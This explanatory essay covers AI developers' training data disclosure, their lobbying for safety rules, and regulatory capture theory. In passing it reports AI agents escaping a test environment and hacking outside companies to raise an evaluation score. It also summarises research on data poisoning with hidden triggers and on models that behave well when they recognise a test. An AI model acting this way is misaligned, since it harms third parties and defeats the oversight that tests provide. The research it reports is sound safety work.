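# Training data transparency and AI developers' support for regulation: motives and evidence of regulatory capture

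## What training data disclosure, provenance and regulatory capture mean

Training data is the text, images, audio, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, crawl it from the web, license it from publishers, pay people to write it, generate it with other models and collect it from their own users. Outsiders know little about the data used to train any of these models.

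Several of the same companies ask governments for safety regulation, and their leaders praise openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promising to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". There are four competing explanations for the gap between such statements and the companies' silence about training data. Developers may sincerely fear what advanced models could do and consider data a side issue. They may want rules that keep rivals out. They may expect lawsuits if they reveal what they copied. Or they may doubt that anyone can trace training data well enough to make the effort worthwhile.

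### Levels of disclosure

Data provenance is a record of where training data came from, who made it, on what terms the developer obtained it and how the developer changed it. A company can keep excellent records without disclosing them. Traceability is an outsider's ability to check whether a given work or dataset went into training. It depends on how much the developer discloses, which can vary widely.

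In a hypothetical case, a small press published a novel, *The Ferry at Low Water*, in 2012 and put the opening chapter on its website. Someone else scanned the whole book and uploaded it to a pirate library. The novelist wants to know whether a chatbot was trained on her book.

The least a developer can give a novelist is a general description of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the data in one sentence as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. Either phrase could cover her novel, so she cannot tell whether it was used. OpenAI's later statement under a Californian disclosure law adds synthetic, human-labelled and user data to the list. Orr observes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that copyright holders still cannot tell from it whether their work was included.

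A list of datasets is a more detailed form of disclosure. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, lists five datasets with their sizes and shares of the training mix. Two of them, Books1 and Books2, held 12 billion and 55 billion tokens (word fragments), and each made up 8% of the mix. The novelist could tell from this that GPT-3 learned from a great many books, but not which ones, because OpenAI had released neither collection, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

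She does much better when the listed datasets are open to inspection. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a public 800-gigabyte text collection, traces the collection's Books3 component to a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing tracker. Books3 held around 200,000 books from pirate sources, and Meta trained LLaMA on it, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). If a developer names Books3, anyone with a copy can search it for *The Ferry at Low Water*.

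The next kind of disclosure is a list of crawled domains. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the public summary required by the EU AI Act must name the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, or the top 5% for small firms. If the pirate library's address appears, the novelist knows that a crawler visited a site that held her book, but not whether it fetched the book or whether the developer later discarded the text. For GPT-3, OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of web text and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Her publisher's own site would probably not be listed, because its volume is tiny.

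An answer about a single work would suit her better. She would send in a title, the developer would search its records, and she would get a yes or a no. OpenAI's page for the GPT-2 dataset once gave an email address for people who believed their work was in the training text and wanted it removed, but it didn't promise to tell them whether the work was there. Even a real lookup service would leave her relying on the developer's search. She could believe a yes, since it is against the developer's interest, but a no might only mean that the search missed a retitled edition or a long excerpt in a review.

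Under confidential access, a regulator or auditor inspects the data or the full records and keeps them secret. The company discloses far more this way than through any summary, but the novelist may learn nothing unless the regulator takes up her complaint. Certification is similar in that a certifier examines a dataset and vouches for it. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* compares certification with publishing datasets and publishing summaries, and argues that all of them have problems with some combination of effectiveness, feasibility, cost, trade secrets and privacy.

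The most demanding level is a technical proof of what the model learned from. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before training and saves copies of the model during training. A checker then reruns parts of the training to see whether the results match the saved copies. The novelist would no longer have to take the developer's word that her book was in the data. Proving that it was absent is harder, because the checker must also establish that the developer used no other data.

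These levels are ordered by how much the developer gives up, but their usefulness to the novelist follows a slightly different order. She would prefer an honest answer about her book to a regulator having confidential access to everything.

### Two kinds of provenance, two kinds of rule

"Provenance" has a second meaning in AI policy. Output provenance refers to marks or metadata showing that an AI system produced a piece of content. Forbes, in *Balancing innovation with fairness*, separates the two meanings by stage. The input stage concerns what data developers used and whether they obtained it lawfully, while the output stage concerns labels, metadata and content credentials. A company can therefore do serious work on "provenance" without disclosing anything about its training data. For example, readers of a correctly labelled machine-written novel know that a machine wrote it, but a novelist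 can't tell from the label whether that machine was trained on her work.

Rules divide similarly into safety rules and data disclosure rules. Safety rules target dangerous capabilities through testing, risk assessment, incident reports or licences. Data disclosure rules require developers to reveal something about their training data. California has a law of each kind, and the EU AI Act contains both.

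Most of the provenance duties in dispute are laws or bills, so "regulation or provenance" is a poor description of the choice. Some disclosure is voluntary, as under a Canadian code that calls on developers to describe the types of data they train on. But a company that supports a testing bill and opposes a dataset bill prefers one kind of regulation to another, and it is more useful to ask how the two kinds differ.

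### What data disclosure is for

Much of the political pressure for disclosure comes from concerns about copyright. A rights holder who sues must prove that the developer used her work, and Matulionyte points out that this is especially hard when developers keep their datasets secret. An author who would rather sell a licence also needs to know whether and how a developer uses her book. Forbes notes that developers hold nearly all the information, so a claimant may have to pay for litigation and court-ordered discovery just to find out whether she has a case.

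Privacy is a separate interest. People whose forum posts or chatbot conversations became training text may object even if they own no copyright worth enforcing. Researchers want to see the data partly so they can measure its skews directly. Web crawlers, for example, can over-represent older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources, according to work that Orr cites. Researchers also need to know whether the training data included questions from the tests used to evaluate the model. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and dropped the benchmark from its results.

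The two kinds of rule overlap on safety. Training data can contain dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, which a developer may not have filtered out. It can also contain poisoned text, which an attacker plants so that the model misbehaves when a trigger later appears in its input. Outsiders with access to the data could look for both. A developer whose main worry is catastrophic misuse therefore has some reason to favour data disclosure, at least to a regulator. Full publication is riskier, since a detailed inventory might guide attackers to the most dangerous material.

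Orr doubts that lists of training data, however long, can deliver real accountability, because they show what a developer included but not why, or how anyone could contest the choice. That is a fair complaint for research on bias, but a novelist has a simpler need, since she can begin a claim or a negotiation once she knows that her book was in the data.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of the AI companies often use the term "regulatory capture" loosely. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply it only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, donations or control over what information reaches officials.

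Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a resulting rule that harms the public. If officials write a bad rule without industry's help, that is a different kind of failure. Nor is it capture when a company lobbies successfully for a rule that serves the public, or lobbies for a harmful rule and loses. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable, particularly in AI, where regulators need the companies' technical knowledge.

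Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In protective capture, established companies secure strict rules that shut out rivals. The standard example is a licence that newcomers cannot afford. Wei and colleagues trace this classic model to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. In weakening capture, companies dilute, delay or block rules, or prevent their enforcement. Most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean the protective form, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

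Weakening capture could hurt the novelist. Suppose lobbyists weakened a disclosure law until the summary it required contained nothing she could use. That would be capture if the public would have been better off with the fuller version. This is hard to judge, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is, and the fuller version would also have had drawbacks.

Neither condition concerns motive. If a company wants to shut out its rivals but fails, there is no capture despite the bad intent. Proving that a developer acted from self-interest therefore does not prove capture, and a developer that sincerely fears AI may still obtain bad rules.

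### How disclosure shrank

Developers used to reveal more. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers described training GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to with approval, and in 2020 they published the GPT-3 table. When OpenAI released GPT-4 as a commercial product in March 2023, it gave only the single sentence on data and declined to say more about how it built the dataset. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which mattered more. Most of the copyright suits against AI developers came later, so existing litigation cannot fully explain the change, though fear of future suits could have contributed. That October, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quoted the researcher Rishi Bommasani as saying that companies in the field were becoming less transparent.

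The decline reached models that anyone can download. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, those with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Part of that fall reflects a shift in downloads from small research-era language tools to large commercial models. In August 2026 Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium described in the same publication, which released its model's weights, data and training code together.

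The broadest measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop came from a harder test, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of several old ones. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

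Companies scored lowest on data. They averaged 15% on data properties (size, languages, subject matter, outside access and replicability), and eight of the thirteen scored zero. They averaged 31% on how they acquired their data, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for model inputs, which include computing power as well as data.

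The scores for individual companies show the puzzle more sharply than the averages do.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average of all thirteen | 31% | 15% | 32% | 37% |

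Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal about their models' risks and what they did to reduce them, but almost nothing about the data. Not all frontier developers follow this pattern, since xAI scored zero in all four columns and Meta disclosed slightly more about data than about safety.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages companies from revealing their data, but they say such pressures cannot explain the differences in disclosure between companies, which they attribute largely to organisational choice. IBM's perfect scores on data show that a commercial developer can disclose this much. But IBM sells its models to other businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in them, and it put the total cost of one Granite 3 model at about $10 million. A company that spends far more on a model, and also sells it to the public, may have much more to lose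 by disclosing as much.

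## The view that developers back safety rules because they fear the harms

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that his industry would do significant harm to the world. He proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models, safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. His proposals did not cover training data, but Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about musicians whose songs OpenAI had used to train a music generator, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, pointed out that outsiders did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

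People who hold this view mostly believe Altman when he says he is afraid. They think developers see dangerous abilities before anyone else, are frightened by some of them, and ask for rules aimed at those abilities. On this view, developers say little about training data because they don't think it is the source of the danger.

Events in July 2026 made it easier to believe that developers fear the harms. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a security evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

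A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". All 1,134 initial signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The letter is decent evidence of what staff believe, since many of them own shares that a slowdown could hurt, but weaker evidence of what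 they would give up, because they were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks, and wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he worked on AI risk as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed, and came to think that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build the technology and how well societies govern it. He considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants everyone at the frontier to slow down.

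### What Amodei's plan would require

The November essay outlines a law with five parts. The table lists each part beside the closest thing Anthropic already does. Its description of the law combines the accounts in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), *AI*, a two-part newsletter commentary.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own practice |
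|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties; government power to block releases and training runs | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with roughly the access of an employee | Has begun working with them |
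| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |

Only companies at or near the frontier would have to comply. Amodei adds two conditions: states should be free to go further than the federal government "in most areas", and obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

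Neither Stanton nor Parekh reports any duty to disclose training data among the five principles. Amodei comes closest when he says that losing control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained", and when he cites code for filtering data as an example of the mundane work companies already hand to AI. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, had a similar emphasis. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists these disclosures from it: a safety framework, system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks), a risk report at least every six months, and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days.

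### Why a sincere advocate might put testing first

The argument for this ranking starts with the claim that two models with the same abilities and safeguards pose the same risk, even if one developer licensed all its training data and the other has no records of where its data came from. A model that can help someone make a pathogen, for example, is dangerous whether it learned biology from licensed or pirated textbooks.

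An official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should therefore test it, because a list of its sources would be a poor substitute. Developers now build many abilities through trial and error on tasks, after the model has finished learning from text, and a list of documents may not reveal them. If *The Ferry at Low Water* was in the data, its author would care a great deal, but that fact would not help anyone judge whether the model can break into a power station's computers.

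Legislators also have limited time, and regulators have few technical staff. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years could reasonably put all their political effort into testing and leave authors' rights to others.

This argument explains why a developer would leave training data out of a safety plan, but not why it would resist a data disclosure rule that someone else proposed. A developer that merely thought training data unimportant would have no reason to fight the rule, so resistance needs a further reason, such as cost, lawsuits, or the worry that a public inventory would lead attackers to dangerous material.

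### The costly-signal test

Developers can easily say they fear AI's harms whether or not they do, so a sceptic will want better evidence. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained when a signal is credible, using education as his example. An employer can treat a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, so long as less able workers find the degree harder to get. Similarly, support for a rule is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be much less willing to give it.

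To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. If a rule is nearly free, perhaps 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would back it, so the company's support raises that probability only to 51%. If the rule is expensive, perhaps 60% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would back it, so support raises the probability to 75%.

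A rule's expected burden on a company is what it requires beyond the company's current practice, multiplied by the chance that the rule takes effect. That chance may be low for a federal law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, although another academic in the same article thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. A company could endorse a very strict bill believing that it would never have to comply.

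By this standard, Amodei's support for risk assessments and embedded evaluators is weak evidence for this view. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company. Extending assessments to models that are never released would add a real requirement. But outside monitoring places little burden on a company if the monitors cannot punish it. Amodei compares his proposal to banking supervision, but Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties on banks.

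A government power to block training would burden developers far more. Parekh's second instalment of *AI* (2026) describes the testing and pacing principles together as close to a licence to train, which is not far from what Altman proposed in 2023. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that the company fears the harms. Politico published the draft in October. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might even make a dangerous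 release harder to stop than it is now.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned an existing framework into legal language and left out things the company would like to see in law. He said some of the pacing ideas were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded. Cimino's explanation is reasonable for the waiting period, which Amodei had not yet proposed in detail, but it does not explain why the draft made it so hard to block a model. Text that a company gives legislators in private is probably a better guide to what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive, so the November plan deserves much less credit in light of the October draft.

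The speed limit looks burdensome, particularly for whichever company is ahead. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a leader's advantage. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, or 16% to 23% as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain humanity only 84 days, and argues that a company which believes it may destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. But the gap between 14 days and 90 doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who fears careless rivals has a good reason to want them bound too, and Amodei argues that a single defecting company could put the public at risk.

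It is harder to tell how much the pacing principle would cost Anthropic. In September Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or blocking models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. He now prefers the block because it rewards companies for making models safer, but it would also favor companies that already spend heavily on safety. Anthropic has at least delayed its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". But Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors reward restraint, an insincere company might show restraint too. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price had dipped the week before, but the rise is a reason not to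 assume that the delay was costly.

The most persuasive parts of the plan may be the two that attracted the least attention. Amodei rejects making compliance a defence in court, and he largely rejects replacing stricter state laws with federal law. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would ask for both. He also seems to have become more opposed to federal preemption since June, when Anthropic's framework accepted a "surgical" version under which federal law would displace state law on the specific safety functions it covered. Under either position, states could apparently still require data disclosure, which lies outside those functions.

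OpenAI has given less of this kind of evidence recently. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they did not specify an enforcer or a waiting period. However, OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which was an actual sacrifice.

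### Training data as a safety matter

Recent experiments suggest that where training data comes from can affect how dangerous a model is. The case for putting testing first depends on the claim that it has little effect, so that claim needs qualifying.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone build a biological weapon. They then trained the models further on such text to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Filtering data before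 training is therefore a safety measure in itself, though an incomplete one, and an outsider cannot assess it without knowing something about the data.

Because attackers can poison training data, a text's origin matters as well as its content. Souly and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger in the main experiments only made a model produce gibberish, and the models were small by commercial standards, so the results don't show how to sabotage a frontier system. But 250 documents are very hard to find by reading through billions, and a record of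 who supplied each document, and when, would give investigators somewhere to start.

OpenAI found that test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data. This problem, called contamination, is especially awkward for advocates of testing because it makes test results less reliable. A model that has seen the questions in a biology exam will look more capable than it is. If a model has read descriptions of a safety test, it may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, which would make the model seem safer than it is.

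Defenders of the developers can fairly reply that a regulator would need only confidential access to inspect the filters, the checks for poisoned text and the search for leaked test questions. Amodei already proposes that companies share sensitive information about risks with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", and an evaluator with an employee's access could in principle look at data records too. Confidential access would answer the safety objection almost completely. A developer who refuses it also cannot say that it is protecting the public from a published list of dangerous material.

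### Mixed motives and confidential audits

A company or a person can be moved by both fear and self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slower one. The two motives are hard to separate because Amodei believes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, and that it does so more strongly when it leads. If he is right, the same decision will often both make money and reduce risk, so outsiders can learn little about which motive is stronger from watching Anthropic pursue commercial success.

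Confidential data audits would distinguish the motives better. A developer moved only by fear of harm should agree to let a trusted inspector examine its filtering, its defences against poisoning and its test contamination, though it might insist on strict security and complain about the staff time. It should also be willing to extend its embedded evaluators' access to the records of its training data. It would have no particular reason to mind if the inspector also learned which novels the data included. Fear of catastrophe could explain why a developer opens its filtering records, but not why it forbids the inspector to write down where the text came from or to answer a question from a rights holder.

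## The view that developers back rules that keep rivals out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on frontier AI on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises the Axios report.

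One version of the regulatory capture charge is that leading AI developers ask for safety rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't. On this view, these developers have no interest in data disclosure because it wouldn't keep anyone out.

### Why a company might want regulation

Stigler made the classic argument in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He argued that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the oil industry, but that it had not sought a cash subsidy because existing refiners would have had to share the money with every newcomer.

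Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control who enters it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He considered an occupational licence an effective barrier because practising without one is a crime.

Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour large firms. For example, the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank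 banking reforms led many smaller banks to close. Critics of the AI companies need only this milder claim, because they can accept that a safety rule would prevent harm and still object to its effect on competition.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs. A company that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money first and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they sell less and it can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business. A mandatory product standard, for example, might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

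Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. When the strategy leaves customers' demand unchanged, the price rise is:

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost × (1 − s)e ÷ [(1 − s)e + d]

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is s, e measures how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price, and d measures how strongly customers' demand does. If s is 50%, e is 2 and d is 1, a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost lets the dominant firm charge 50 cents more, so the firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. It gains much less if customers can easily do without the product.

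Many safety rules would not raise marginal costs much. A developer writes a risk report once, however many customers it has. The expense makes a small rival less profitable but doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer. A dominant firm would therefore benefit mainly if the expense drove rivals out or stopped new ones from entering.

Neither theory explains much about people who sincerely want the rule. Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws, and bootleggers support them too because their legal competitors have to close. Yandle thought such alliances worked best where there was a real public concern,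 such as the harm done by alcohol.

R Street, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Developers would then be the bootleggers, who supported the bans because they profited from them, though a chief executive with mixed motives could be both. Evidence that Amodei is sincere therefore doesn't refute the claim that the law he wants would protect Anthropic.

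### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance. A firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 50%, and would probably close or stop making the kind of model the rule covers.

A size threshold removes the effect. If the rule applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, the small firm pays nothing. A firm just above the threshold pays 2% of its revenue, which is unlikely to put it out of business.

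A licence can restore the effect. Suppose a developer needs a licence to train any model above a certain capability, and the licence costs $10 million and takes six months to obtain. The revenue threshold no longer helps the small firm, because the requirement depends on the model's capability. If the firm spends $30 million a year on staff and computers, the wait costs it another $15 million, for a total of $25 million, or 125% of its annual revenue. The large firm may also have to wait, but it can sell its existing models in the meantime.

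| Rule | Cost to a firm earning $50 billion | Cost to a firm earning $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $10 million a year | 0.02% of revenue | 50% of revenue |
| Same cost, with firms under $500 million exempt | 0.02% | Nothing |
| Licence for capable models, with a six-month wait | 0.02%, plus a delay to its next model | 125%, including the wait |
| Levy of 0.5% of revenue | $250 million | $100,000 |

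The last row shows that a rule can also cost large firms far more than small ones. A company that wanted protection would much prefer the $10 million fixed cost to the levy.

The danger to companies that compete at the frontier is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because anyone who can raise the money to train a frontier model can probably find another $10 million. The cost would matter more to developers of cheaper models. IBM, for example, said it spent $10 million in total on one of its Granite 3 models.

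### Who makes the charge

Sacks's work as a venture capitalist bears on his charge, because people who invest in start-ups often benefit from light regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks said in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports his suggestion that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". If it was, that would show that Anthropic had planned a campaign, but not that it wanted to exclude rivals. Amodei would also keep companies open to lawsuits, so he and Sacks are closer on liability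 than the charge suggests.

Investors and developers of open models had made similar accusations since 2023. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's image against AI executives who asked for regulation. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had good commercial reasons to oppose the rules, though they could still be right. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a strict licensing system might have stopped it.

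The charge is more persuasive when it comes from people who want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf also wants regulation and objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Altman and Musk should oppose a law that would protect Anthropic from OpenAI and xAI, so their support suggests that any protection would be for the leading companies as a group, at the expense of those behind them. The three men could also agree because they are all worried about AI.

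In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) extends the charge to most laws written for a particular technology. He argues that a few large companies gain a great deal from shaping such laws, while the costs are spread so thinly that few others resist. He would rely mainly on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud. That would leave incumbents fewer special rules to shape, but courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is inadequate for harms as severe as a pandemic.

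Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, makes a philosophical argument that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to "unjustly enrich themselves". Suppose three companies lobby for a licensing requirement that prevents an engineered pandemic but also doubles their profits. This isn't capture under Wei and colleagues' public-interest definition, because the public is much better off, but it might be under Metcalf's if the companies have no just claim to the extra money. Someone who accepts Metcalf's definition could keep the safety requirement and tax away the extra profit.

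### Who gained from the American rules of 2026

The United States adopted something close to a licensing system in 2026, so it is possible to ask who benefited. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, though it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

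The government soon applied that discretion to Anthropic. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

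OpenAI was affected too, and initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By the end of June, criticism of the restrictions on both companies was mounting, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis from October, describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. The administration had still not published its framework, and Conner could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it.

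Anthropic was the clearest loser. It had asked for regulation more insistently than most of its rivals, and the government took its two best models off the market for three weeks. Its competitors gained during that time because, as Cody notes, comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The executive branch gained more by showing that it could stop a release without a new law from Congress.

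This weakens the view that the leading developers control American AI policy. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because they had not asked for these particular rules. A company might want a predictable licensing requirement that excludes its rivals but get an unpredictable one that excludes it too. Stigler himself described the state as a potential threat to every industry as well as a potential resource.

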